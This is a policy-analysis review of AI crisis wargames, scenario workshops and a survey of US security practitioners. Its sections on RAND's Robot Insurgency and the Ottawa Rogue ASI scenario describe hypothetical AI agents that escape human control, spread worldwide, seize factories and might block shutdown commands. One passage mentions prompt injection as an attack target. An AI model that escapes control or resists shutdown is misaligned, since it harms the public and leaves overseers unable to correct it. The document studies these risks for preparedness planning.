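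The two disagreements are separate. A player can believe both that AGI will give its first owner a lasting advantage and that people may fail to control it. That player has the hardest choice, because hurrying makes the United States more likely to win but also makes winning more likely to end in disaster. A player who holds neither belief can be calm about both the Chinese program and the company's claim.

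A third source of disagreement was how much time remained, which Predd and colleagues trace to what each player meant by AGI. Hearing the same claim from the company, a player who took AGI to mean a model that could do most office work might have expected gradual change, because businesses and armed forces would need months or years to make use of it. Another player might have thought the important decisions had to come within weeks, taking AGI to mean a system that could quickly make itself far more capable than people. These differences in definition helped determine whether a player wanted to call Congress or bypass it.

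Supporters of a race and supporters of an entente needed much the same information. The US can't be sure of outrunning China without knowing how close China is, or rely on an agreement without being able to tell whether China is keeping it. An agreement that neither side can check may not survive the first rumor of a secret data center. This shared need probably helps explain why verification was a common theme across the runs when so much else was in dispute.

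### How much six runs can show

Six runs in the series format can accommodate 60 to 96 players, too few for reliable percentages. RAND's key takeaways therefore describe what players "often" advocated, or what players with a given belief went on to recommend. Readers can't tell from this wording whether most players held a position, let alone whether most US security officials do.

Players also had little time to speak. In a two-hour game with 10 to 16 players, each would have about 7 to 12 minutes, even if the expert and the facilitator said nothing. That is enough time to take a position on China and AGI, but not to test it against a determined opponent.

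In 1995, Molander and colleagues at RAND also ran their exercise six times. They looked for a strong statistical consensus on how serious the threat from network attacks was and did not find one, but they did find broad agreement on some next steps, such as putting one office in charge. They also noticed that players' views of the problem almost always shifted during a game. Their own views had shifted too, because they saw more hard problems the longer they worked on the subject. If the AGI games have a similar effect, players' views at the end are partly a result of having played.

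The 1995 games also show how the designers' own ideas can end up in the findings. The designers had included a proposal for a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a core of systems and rules that would keep the country running during an attack. Players liked it, and the final report recommended studying whether it was feasible. Because the players were given the proposal, their approval doesn't show that six groups had thought of the same solution. In the AGI games, too, players receive courses of action written by RAND, presented as the work of their imaginary staffs.

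The order of events in Two Moonshots may have mattered too. Players heard about the Chinese program first, so they had already spent a turn thinking about a race when the US company asked for help. If the company's request had come first, they might have treated it mainly as a question of safety or of how to regulate a powerful firm. Running the turns in reverse with similar groups would show how much of the enthusiasm for faster development came from the order.

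Nobody plays China in the standard format of Two Moonshots, whereas rival teams in Intelligence Rising could accept an offer, reject it or cheat. Players in Two Moonshots could recommend an entente, but nobody could refuse it, so the game shows why some Americans might want such an agreement but offers no evidence about whether Beijing would sign one. It also offers no evidence about whether the aggressive options would succeed, since that would depend on how China reacted.

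The connection between players' beliefs and their recommendations is the exercise's most interesting finding. It is plausible, but observing discussions can't show whether the beliefs shaped the recommendations. One player may have recommended an aggressive response because they believed a first-mover advantage would last. Another may have favored a tough line on China for years and adopted the belief that best supported it. RAND could test this by asking players for their views before the game, then giving groups different evidence about how long a lead would last. If the groups then made different recommendations, their beliefs probably had some influence.

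Smith and colleagues write that judgments about the best policies will have to wait until a single scenario has been run enough times. They also planned to rerun their own scenario after giving players some of the capabilities that earlier groups had asked for, to see whether these would help. A similar test of Two Moonshots would give players a trustworthy assessment of the company's model in the second turn. Better verification would be very valuable if players then agreed on what to do. If they still split between racing and an entente, their disagreement would be about values or about China, which testing a model could not resolve.

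The six runs also leave open what the United States would do if it decided that a Chinese program was about to succeed and had to be stopped. CNAS recommended in August 2026 that the government hold a separate scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene.

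## Exercises on cyberattack, uncontrolled AI agents and biological misuse, 2025 to 2026

Players in Two Moonshots had to judge dangers that had not yet hurt anyone, but in the exercises that followed, the harm had usually begun already, and players had to limit it while still working out what had happened. Most of these exercises used RAND's two-turn "Day After" method. RAND also applied the method to economic crises, and Sytsma reports what players in those 26 games thought they would need if social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control were at risk of collapse.

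### A cyberattack with no known attacker

RAND held all four runs of Robot Insurgency within two months. The scenario opens with a cyberattack on computer-controlled machines, including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the equipment that runs water and power networks. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world but can't tell the players who is responsible.

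Smith and colleagues found that players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favored |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI agent | Work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading |

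China is the enemy in the first case and a partner in the other two, so players saw the responses as mutually exclusive. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. A president who had wrongly blamed China and spent that week sending forces toward Taiwan would now have to ask Beijing for help.

Waiting for proof was also risky. Players in every run worried about further attacks and said this uncertainty would push them toward more aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. So the lack of information that made retaliation dangerous also made players want to act sooner. In all four runs, some players proposed spending more on the ability to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly.

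They also looked for "no-regret" responses, meaning steps worth taking whoever the attacker was. Players suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military command networks, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps could still do serious harm. Isolating a data center might cut a hospital off from records it stores there, and players asked for estimates of how their emergency measures would affect society.

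Learning that AI agents were responsible did not fully settle who was to blame, because someone had built the agents. Players wanted to be able to trace the agents' origin or owner and find out whether the attack was an accident. If an agent had escaped from an American laboratory, for example, the US government would have to explain itself to every other country under attack. If a foreign intelligence service had released the agent on purpose and then lost control of it, the United States might want an apology and the service's technical records.

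### Fighting agents that have already spread

By the second turn, the agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. This is a loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how such a crisis would start, but they emphasized it because the potential damage is so large. RAND paid for the work partly with gifts from donors, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who also fund work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

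All four groups questioned whether the government could shut down infected machines on a large scale. A selective shutdown would require officials to know which machines were in the country, which were vulnerable and who could turn them off. Players lacked that information, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which is too broad to show, for example, which electrical substation to disconnect first.

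Some players thought off switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, since an agent that controlled a robot's software might be able to block a shutdown command. Many robots come from abroad, so foreign manufacturers would have to cooperate. Two groups also discussed the security and civil rights problems of putting such switches in many products. An attacker could also exploit a switch that lets the government stop every delivery robot in a city.

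Players in every run also wanted to attack the agents, though they were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Neither would be enough against software that had copied itself around the world, because copies elsewhere would survive. A pulse weapon would also damage equipment needed for recovery. Some players saw value in capturing copies of the AI to study, which might reveal a weakness they all shared.

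Attacking a rival government's model is a different decision from attacking a rogue agent, which no government has an obvious reason to defend. In RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario, written up in March 2026, China gains an AI-enabled lead in cyber operations. The United States might then consider stealing or sabotaging the Chinese model. It would know whom it was attacking, but China could retaliate. The benefit might also be brief, because China would still have the original after a theft and could restore a sabotaged model from a backup.

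In Robot Insurgency, many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. They stressed preparations that would help the country survive an attack it could not stop. All four groups wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure such as finance, food and health care. One group said the agents would probably have compromised telephone and internet networks, so officials would need a separate, trusted way to talk to companies and allies.

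At least some players in each run thought that defending against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI, and they wanted a plan for continuing to develop it during a crisis. This could conflict with the plans to isolate data centers, since defensive models also run in data centers. A government would have to decide in advance which ones to protect for defensive use.

The two groups that discussed the public disagreed about what to ask people to do. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery and make the crisis worse.

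Players in all four runs wanted to set up a back channel to China before any crisis, for dealing with a rogue AI. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of a weakened United States. A government can do both, as Washington and Moscow did during the Cold War. But the back channel, like the hotlines proposed at the 2023 workshop, would work only if Chinese officials responded.

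RAND made small changes to the scenario and the suggested responses over the four runs. The changes probably matter little for a wish as general as faster attribution, but they make it harder to tell whether groups differed because of who was playing or because of what they had been given.

### A state-backed model and an open-weight rival

In the exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, players knew from the start who owned the AI model and could influence that owner. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In the scenario Shamir and colleagues describe, participants played cabinet members whose government had publicly backed and funded the developer of FlowGPT, a leading AI model. Criminals were using FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks.

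Players spent part of the exercise debating whether the situation counted as a crisis. A country always suffers some cybercrime, and no single theft or shutdown marks the point at which it becomes a national emergency. Players wanted thresholds agreed in advance. For example, attacks on a certain number of hospitals in one week might automatically trigger a cabinet meeting. Agencies also had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't tell which to protect first.

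The government's investment in FlowGPT made it harder for the European players to act, even though they knew that criminals were behind the attack. Restricting the model would have meant admitting a failure of oversight and turning against a company that ministers had presented as a strategic asset. In Robot Insurgency, players hesitated because they didn't know who was attacking.

In the second turn, a competitor releases an open-weight model that is as capable as FlowGPT and has few safety constraints. Until then, the government could press FlowGPT's developer to block suspicious accounts or refuse certain requests. But criminals can download the rival model and run it on private computers, where no company can block them, and nobody can recall the copies. Restricting FlowGPT would now do much less to stop the attacks, and it might take a useful tool away from people defending their networks.

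The designers built this loss of control over access into the scenario, so the exercises show what officials look for when restrictions stop working, but not how soon an open-weight model would match a leading one. Players' proposals for protecting infrastructure ranged from limiting access to the model to simulating attacks on critical systems so that defenders could find weaknesses before criminals did. Players also thought specific, practical advice for the organizations most at risk would be more useful than broad public warnings or silence.

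Players considered whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly with potential adversaries. Wider sharing could help more countries block the same criminals, but it could reveal how investigators had detected them. Players found international negotiations too slow for a crisis and wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly.

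### An accidental pandemic

The Viral Uplift exercises dealt with a harm that can continue after all the computers involved are switched off. Shenk and colleagues ran ten exercises with 119 participants, more than twice as many as Robot Insurgency had. The participants included senior officials, analysts and subject specialists. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, causing a global pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to get similar biological weapons.

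An important question for players was whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. As a force multiplier, AI would mainly help people who already have much of the necessary skill, so a trained virologist might finish in months what used to take years. It would be a game changer if it enabled attacks that weren't feasible before, perhaps by people with little training.

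The answer also affects whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular threat actors, which players debated. Intelligence agencies have a fairly small group to watch if only skilled people with well-equipped laboratories can use the help. If almost anyone can, the group is too large to watch and restricting the models looks more attractive. But players pointed out that restrictions can also hold up vaccine research and commercial work. Restrictions would also do little once people could download an unrestricted model with the same abilities, as in the European exercises.

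Players rated better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to develop. Health agencies could, for example, test wastewater for unfamiliar viruses to notice an outbreak before hospitals filled up. This would help whether a virus came from a weapons program, a laboratory accident or an animal, and whether or not AI helped to make it. Surveillance is therefore a more robust investment than a rule about AI models, whose value depends on the threat requiring AI.

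Identifying the culprit also matters less at first than in Robot Insurgency. Doctors and vaccine makers need to know what the virus is, but much of their work would be the same whoever released it. Who released it becomes important when a government considers punishment or tries to stop the others racing for similar weapons. Players discussed thresholds for deterrence and escalation, but a threat to retaliate can prevent an accident only by making people more careful or persuading them not to build the weapon.

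### Members of Congress against an AI agent

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise on July 21, 2026, in which members of two House committees, one on homeland security and one on competition with China, played the US government. An AI agent called Red Kraken played the Chinese government. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the organizers had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

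The game takes place in the summer of 2027, when a huge Chinese military exercise has in effect quarantined Taiwan. US intelligence analysts suspect that Chinese hackers have begun to target the ports, railways and airports that American forces would need. According to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026), the players did not know whether Beijing was applying pressure, imposing a blockade or preparing to invade. They had to consider whether moving US forces would deter China or escalate the crisis. Outside the game, US intelligence agencies had assessed earlier in 2026 that China was not planning to invade in 2027.

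Each side divided a limited supply of tokens among ten targets, and won a target by placing three more tokens on it than the other side. Five were traditional targets, such as ports and freight rail. The other five involved newer weaknesses, including stolen login details, false information and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads.

The game had three moves:

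1. The US team spread its defenses across old and new targets. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days, while trains and aircraft kept running.
2. The US team protected the main transport centers but left important commercial services exposed. Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with the logistics software and technology companies that connect shippers to the military.
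3. The US team continued to defend broadly. Red Kraken went after undefended AI-enabled software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo, with the aim of corrupting the information that people used to make decisions.

CSIS thinks even a three-day delay could matter, because a backlog at a few ports can spread to trucks, trains and warehouses just as Washington is trying to mobilize. On this view, Beijing would benefit from the delay without having to permanently destroy anything.

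The rules help explain Red Kraken's success. Suppose each side has 20 tokens and the defenders place two on every target. An attacker who responds to that choice can put five tokens on each of four targets and win all four. Red Kraken responded to the US team's choices, so a much simpler program might also have beaten a defense spread this thinly.

CSIS concluded that the game had demonstrated "how effective a trained agent can be at mimicking Beijing", but that claim goes further than the evidence. CSIS notes that the attack on the ports resembled the work of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, but an agent trained on past Chinese operations is likely to produce familiar moves. A better test would be to leave some operations out of the training material and check whether the agent could predict them. CSIS could also compare the agent's moves with those of human China specialists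 in the same game. Still, the game gave players an opponent that reacted to their moves, which RAND's standard format does not.

The exercise also offers little evidence about how much China would gain from better AI. The event notice, CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026), lists as part of the exercise's subject the effects of China obtaining AI as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find flaws in software. To measure those effects, CSIS would have to run the game again with weaker AI for China and compare the damage.

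Representative Michael McCaul, who led the members' participation, concluded that the United States needed "a decisive American lead in the AI race". The House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) reports him saying both that China is "no longer months behind us" and that it is three to five months behind. The difference matters for defense because a lead of several months would give American companies time to find and repair software flaws before Chinese models could exploit them.

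The players had lost ground by leaving some systems undefended, and CSIS's own recommendations dealt more with that problem. CSIS wants federal contracts to require secure logins, protected backups, limits on what AI agents may do and manual procedures for when software fails. It also wants Congress to fund more games with AI agents and use them to test draft laws, working with think tanks such as CSIS, which would benefit from that spending.

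### What players needed from AI companies

Players in Robot Insurgency wanted to know what the rogue agents could do, where they had come from and how to counter them. Many pointed out that most people with the skills to answer worked in the private sector. Some suggested building the expertise inside government, and others suggested a rapid partnership with AI laboratories. The government would also depend on the owners of infected networks to report what the agents were doing, and on manufacturers to help shut machines down. A partnership would be most awkward if the laboratory best placed to identify an agent had also built it, because it might be sued after admitting this.

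The European players had that problem with FlowGPT. They had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they relied on risk assessments that its developer provided voluntarily and might have biased. They wanted independent experts and regular information from developers, and saw public funding and government contracts as leverage to get that information. This leverage would do little to persuade the maker of the open-weight rival if that company did not want public money.

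Members of Congress relied on Anthropic for information before their game began. The company had briefed the House Homeland Security Committee and, in May 2026, given members a live demonstration of Mythos finding software flaws. McCaul cited the briefings when he told players how much damage the model could do in the wrong hands. The committee concluded from the demonstration that federal agencies urgently needed to be able to use advanced American models for defense. That may well be right, but Anthropic sells such models, so the committee had reason to want a second opinion.

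In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) objects to how people use such scenarios, citing a news report that AI companies were rehearsing for the day after a major AI-enabled attack and "racing to educate members of Congress". Lawson argues that for 30 years, cybersecurity debates have treated catastrophe as inevitable and the worries of important people as evidence that it is coming. The criticism applies less to RAND's games, which are not meant as predictions. It is harder to dismiss when officials learn about the threat from a company that builds the technology. The independent testing that European players asked for would help, because it could show that a model is either less or more dangerous than its maker believes.

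The House Homeland Security Committee has scheduled a hearing on US readiness for a major AI incident, titled *Not If, But When*, for December 10, 2026. None of the four witnesses listed so far works for a developer of leading AI models.

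## Two policy workshops of 2025: the Canadian scenarios exercise and the US Capitol forum

Two workshops in 2025, one in Ottawa in March and one in Washington in September, considered how governments can prepare without knowing which danger will come first, or whether any will. In the crisis exercises, by contrast, the designers chose the danger and players worked out a response. The workshops' organizers asked very different questions, but both groups favored preparations that would be useful whichever forecast proved right.

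### Five futures for 2030

The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held the Ottawa workshop with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who both worked at the think tank, built the scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can reliably control it, and how many companies or states lead its development. They considered five rates of progress, two levels of control and three numbers of leading actors, and selected five of the 30 possible combinations as scenarios.

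The table gives the authors' assumptions and conclusions, not the participants'. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual work.

| Scenario | Assumption about 2030 | Main danger | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Models are little better than in 2026, but more reliable and in use almost everywhere | Criminals and terrorists misuse cheap, capable tools | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defenses |
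| Precarious Precipice | AI beats people at many computer tasks, and AGI may be one breakthrough away | Countries fall behind by adopting too little AI, or lose control of decisions by adopting too much | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more rivals each control a superintelligence | A crisis escalates rapidly into catastrophic war | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
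| Hyperpower | One company or government controls the only superintelligence | Lasting global tyranny | Cooperate internationally so that it serves everyone |
| Rogue ASI | Nobody can control the superintelligence | Human extinction | Cooperate internationally to prevent anyone from building it |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota favored extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them. They call the lack of progress in AI Stall "highly unrealistic", and say the same of reliable human control over a superintelligence, which both Hypercompetition and Hyperpower require. They reject a premise of every scenario except Precarious Precipice and Rogue ASI. They kept AI Stall to isolate the effects of wider adoption, and kept Hypercompetition and Hyperpower because some companies and policymakers hope for a controllable superintelligence.

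None of the five scenarios used at the Ottawa workshop describes a world that has AGI but not superintelligence. The authors left it out because they expected AGI to be a brief stage. Once one human-level system exists, they reasoned, its owner can run many fast copies and use them to build something better. But every copy needs chips and electricity, and if these were scarce, the AGI stage could last for years.

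### What the Canadian participants said

The appendix covers seven discussions, because Hypercompetition and Hyperpower each had two versions. It doesn't list how many participants held each view, and with only about 30 people at the workshop, some views may have come from one or two of them.

Participants who discussed the AI Stall scenario thought the spread of existing tools would matter more than any breakthrough. Even without much technical progress, one said, "adoption will entirely change the national security landscape". They feared that security services would be too slow to notice the change, and that many organizations would come to depend on the same AI system, so that one failure or attack could disable them all. According to the scenario's background text, military AI would widen the gap between the leading AI powers and everyone else, but would not much alter the balance of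 power between the superpowers.

Precarious Precipice raises the concern that a state might suddenly learn to find the mobile weapons its rival relies on for nuclear deterrence. In discussing it, participants focused more on society. They expected people to get most of their information through AI and to trust it less. They also expected workers to forget how to do automated jobs by hand, so a country might be unable to run its infrastructure if its AI systems failed. Participants also foresaw conflict over chips, minerals and energy, with middle powers caught between rival blocs.

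In one version of Hypercompetition, two American companies, two Chinese companies and one from elsewhere control superintelligences. Some participants thought governments would probably try to nationalize the companies once their strategic importance was obvious. In the other version, the American and Chinese governments each have a superintelligence. Participants compared this to the Cold War and feared that one side would attack first because it had misjudged who was ahead. They generally agreed that export controls would be necessary, but that governments would have to design them carefully to avoid raising tensions.

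In the two Hyperpower discussions, participants' judgments depended heavily on who owned the technology. When the United States had the only superintelligence, participants debated its benefits as well as its dangers. Several named nuclear confrontation as the main risk, since a rival might strike before the gap became too wide. Participants also stressed that a rival might strike merely because it believed the superintelligence existed. When China had it, some called the situation "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and nobody identified a benefit.

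Several participants reasoned that the United States was an ally whose values Canada shared. When asked what would happen if American politics changed, some replied that Canada could only hope to stay on good terms with the United States. But the alliance would do little for Canada if a US monopoly provoked the nuclear war that the other group feared.

Participants expected a rogue superintelligence to act faster than officials could decide. They considered using electromagnetic pulses to destroy electronics around the world, but recognized that this would cause mass starvation. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had included a much smaller version of the idea. Participants wanted isolated networks, stockpiles and knowledge stored offline, and above all international agreements to prevent such a situation. One participant compared such preparations to wheelchair ramps, which also help people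 with baby carriages.

In the closing session, a participant said that "the riskiest scenarios were ones for which ASI was in fewest hands". Spreading control more widely would make it harder for one ruler to dominate everyone else, but more owners could then misuse a system or lose control of it. Another participant said that "tech people feel guilty, but intel people just engage with the risks". Several participants said they had never seen such a mix of people discuss the subject.

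### Where the authors went further

The executive summary lists recommendations "raised by the workshop participants", including one to prevent anyone in the world from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. In the appendix's account of the discussion, participants wanted agreements to avoid an uncontrollable superintelligence, and some wanted licenses for AI development, but none is recorded as asking for a worldwide halt to AGI. The recommendation is therefore safer to read as the authors' position.

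Cass-Beggs and da Mota also make a proposal that goes against the participants' trust in the United States. They suggest that even citizens of established democracies might be safer if an international body controlled the most powerful AI, because courts and legislatures might not be able to restrain a leader who controlled both the army and a superintelligence. Rival military powers would belong to the body, and each could threaten to retaliate if another tried to take over.

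Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide their policies into two groups. "No regrets" actions, which would help in most or all of the scenarios, include protecting computer systems, reporting AI incidents, detecting new diseases, retraining workers and protecting whistleblowers. "Necessary bets", such as an emergency plan for shutting down a rogue AI, matter mainly in one scenario. Governments would normally carry out the first group and only draw up plans for the second. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want them to start on both, because AI might advance too suddenly for a plan on paper to help, and they think the cost is small compared with the danger.

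That argument works for a precaution that takes little effort, such as an emergency plan, but some of the bets conflict. One recommendation for AI Stall is to remove regulations that slow adoption, while one for Precarious Precipice is to set international limits on how much of society countries automate, if these prove necessary. A government can prepare for both scenarios, but it can't fully carry out both recommendations at the same time. A worldwide ban would also deprive everyone of the benefits of the forbidden systems, even if the danger turned out to be small.

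### The Capitol forum: what counts as AGI, and when?

The Washington forum had panels instead of scenarios. The panels covered the meaning of AGI, whether the US government needed a grand strategy for it, and competition with China. Members of Congress Bill Foster and Ted Lieu took part. The opening page of the published report mistakenly describes a June 2025 roundtable on biology, using text that also appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026).

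The speakers' three descriptions of AGI would lead officials to watch for different things. If AGI is mental labor limited only by compute, a country's strength depends on its chips and power supply, which other governments can roughly estimate. The speaker who described AGI as a "deception machine" defined it by its effect on governments and armies, which a system might have even if it were poor at science. If AGI is a system that automates AI research, the first signs of it would appear inside AI companies, where officials see little unless the companies tell them.

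Speakers thought all three kinds of system would depend on better reasoning, which they expected to improve unevenly. So they wanted officials to watch for particular abilities, such as working alone for long periods or doing much of the research needed to build new AI. A defense planner would learn very little from a high score on a law school admission test.

Estimates of when AGI would arrive ranged from within the decade to 10 or 20 years away, and some people considered the idea too distant or incoherent to deserve sustained attention. The Federation of American Scientists illustrates the range with public statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the AI critic Gary Marcus, but does not say how many participants held each view. Several participants pointed out that experts' forecasts had been getting shorter.

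A background paper for the forum gave one reason why. Leading models could then succeed about half the time at software tasks that took a person more than two hours, and the length of the tasks they could complete at that success rate was doubling every seven months. If that trend continued, they would be able to do the same with tasks that took a person a month in a little under four years. The paper warned that the projection had many caveats.

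Participants broadly agreed that the uncertainty was a reason to plan early. This makes sense if a government needs years to hire experts and build testing laboratories but might get only months of warning. However, someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 5 percent chance and someone who gives it 80 percent could both support early planning and still disagree widely about how much to spend.

### A Manhattan Project or "AI Plus"?

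In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. Panelists at the Capitol thought a state-led effort to build AGI would be infeasible and might backfire. The original Manhattan Project, the US program that built the first atomic bombs, was secret, centralized and dominated by the government, while AI research is largely open, international and private. The panelists preferred that the government build up its own expertise, work with companies and universities, and plan for emergencies.

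Their objection is strongest against a program that the state runs itself. According to another background paper, the commission had proposed a partnership with private companies, which would not require the government to take over the whole field. Washington could pay for data centers or guard model weights while companies did the research. The panelists' comparison with the 1940s does not show that such a partnership would fail.

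Panelists also doubted that the United States and China were pursuing the same goal. Many US companies aim for AGI, but it seemed to have a smaller role in Chinese strategy. China's "AI Plus" policy promotes the use of AI in existing sectors such as manufacturing and health care, with a target of 90 percent adoption across the economy by 2030. If cheap, "good enough" systems in every factory add more to national strength than a slightly better model in a few laboratories, China could gain ground without reaching AGI first. Several panelists argued that competition between companies was driving the race and that governments were mostly reacting to it.

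This differs greatly from the Chinese crash program in RAND's Two Moonshots scenario. But the panelists relied on public information, and an adoption policy does not rule out a secret program at the frontier. They also saw signs of growing concern in Chinese policy circles about advanced AI.

Panelists distinguished between escalation over AI and escalation through AI. A country that sabotaged a rival's data center to keep the rival from pulling ahead would be escalating over AI. Escalation through AI could happen if a military system misread an exercise as an attack and commanders believed the system. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, who wrote the background papers for all three panels, had already drawn both this distinction and the contrast with "AI Plus" in one of them. Participants who repeated these points may have been agreeing with something they had just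 read.

### Agreement on no-regrets actions

The Federation of American Scientists reports "strong convergence" on no-regrets actions at the forum. Participants repeatedly asked for better planning, coordination and technical understanding inside government. They especially valued war games, because officials could practice handling AI emergencies before a real one occurred.

The Federation then drew up six policy options, which no participant necessarily endorses:

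- definitions of advanced AI based on what it can do
- government capacity to test models
- more war games and contingency plans
- regular exchange of information with leading AI companies
- a central office to coordinate work on AI risks, partly modeled on the National Counterterrorism Center
- closer cooperation with allies, especially those that supply chips

Participants in Ottawa also thought many protective measures would be useful in any of the futures they had discussed, and they too wanted incident reporting, early warning and cooperation with other countries. Players in Robot Insurgency had also looked for "no-regret" steps, but during an attack whose source they did not know. Three different formats therefore led to the same conclusion. People who disagree about the future can easily reach this conclusion because it lets them put off the argument.

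Some of these actions fit that description better than others. Repairing flaws in hospital networks is worthwhile even if AI never improves again, since criminals already attack hospitals. A central office for advanced AI risk is less certain to be worthwhile. If progress stalled, it would still need staff and money, and it might duplicate other agencies' work.

The forum was one of six roundtables in a project funded by the Future of Life Institute. The project's final report, *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), sorts opinion into three camps. One sees AI as overhyped, another as a powerful but normal technology like electricity, and the third as a path to autonomous systems that people may not be able to control. The report suggests that people in more than one camp could support better testing, more transparency and greater government expertise, though for different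 reasons.

Those reasons would matter once an agency had to decide what to test. A skeptic would want to check whether a product works well enough to buy, while someone worried about loss of control would want to check whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. An agency that could fund only one of these programs would still have to choose between the camps.

*Converging Risks* reports that participants across the project disagreed about the pace of AI but broadly agreed on the need for policies that can adapt. This partly confirms the forum's result, but it comes from the same organizers and funder. The project's senior adviser, Andrew Reddie, founded the Berkeley lab that co-hosted the 2023 workshop on confidence-building measures. Joel Predd, who directs RAND's AGI center, is a named contributor.

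### A middle power and a superpower

The Canadians largely treated the future of AI as something other countries would decide. Their scenarios depend on who owns the most powerful systems and whether the owners cooperate, and Canada's influence comes mostly through alliances and treaties. Cass-Beggs and da Mota advise governments outside the leading group to start building agreements that the AI powers could join later. In Washington, participants focused on what their own government lacked, such as testers, plans and a central office. The companies they worried about were mostly American, so Congress could regulate them. Participants discussed allies largely as partners in the supply chain.

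The formats explain some of this difference. The Ottawa organizers asked participants to accept superintelligence as a premise, while the Washington panelists could question whether AGI was a useful term. A US group given the Canadian scenarios might have talked just as much about treaties and tyranny.

Canada's next national AI strategy, released in June 2026, did not address the workshop's main concern. According to the Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* (2026), the strategy often mentions the economic benefits of AI and calls for some sovereign capabilities, but does not discuss security or military matters. The network asked four experts, including da Mota, what the government should consider instead.

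## The 2026 survey of 111 US national-security practitioners

Unlike most organizers of the workshops and exercises, the Institute for Security and Technology counted its participants' views. It started the project in October 2025 with support from the Future of Life Institute. The project's model was Arthur Compton, the physicist who in 1942 had to estimate the chance that the first atomic bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. The institute hoped to learn how security officials weigh the comparable danger of losing control of AI against the technology's benefits.

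The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) lists the intended topics: thresholds for AGI and superintelligence, benefits and harms, timelines, ways of governing AI, and policymakers' appetite for risk. The list does not include who would win a contest between two AI powers. The published results cover catastrophe and control much more than military advantage.

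### Who answered

The institute sent 350 invitations, and 111 people, just under a third, completed the survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026. It recruited through professional networks and then participants' suggestions, so the respondents are a convenience sample, not a random sample of people who work in US national security. The survey took 30 to 50 minutes, and the institute offered $150 to anyone who finished. Sixteen people answered in an interview, where they may have felt more pressure to give respectable answers.

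Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, write in the foreword that they chose the sample size to keep the group from being too biased in either direction. But sample size can't prevent bias, since recruiting 1,000 people through the same networks would have made the percentages steadier without removing any bias in those networks.

Eighty-seven percent of respondents serve or have served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not report current and former officials separately, which matters because someone who left the Pentagon years ago may know little about its current AI programs. Fifty-five percent of respondents named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, and 35 percent named defense, command and weapons. The results therefore reflect the views of people who make or study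 technology policy more than those of people who command forces.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, slightly overstated the group's military background by reporting that nearly half of respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department. The actual figure is 47 percent of respondents with government experience, which is roughly 45 people, or about 41 percent of the full sample.

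The Future of Life Institute has taken a public position on the survey's subject. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. According to the survey report, supporters do not determine its conclusions, and two of the four people who wrote it work for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. But a sponsor can still influence what a survey finds through the choice of topics. The order of the answer options may also have affected the results, since everyone saw them in the same sequence, which can favor those near the top.

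### Military results and their denominators

Each percentage covers only the people who gave a valid answer to that question, and the number of valid answers is mostly unreported. All 111 respondents completed the sections on general risks, warfare and policy, so one percentage point there represents about one person. Far fewer answered the optional specialist sections on cybersecurity, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons.

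| Question | Answers | People answering |
|---|---|---|
| Top three concerns about AI in the military | 62% included decision cycles too fast for human command | Up to 111 |
| Best military opportunities | 73% chose cyber defense, 61% intelligence analysis | Up to 111 |
| How AI will change conflict | 32% unsure, 23% new great-power conflict, 19% more regional conflicts, 15% no significant change | Up to 111 |
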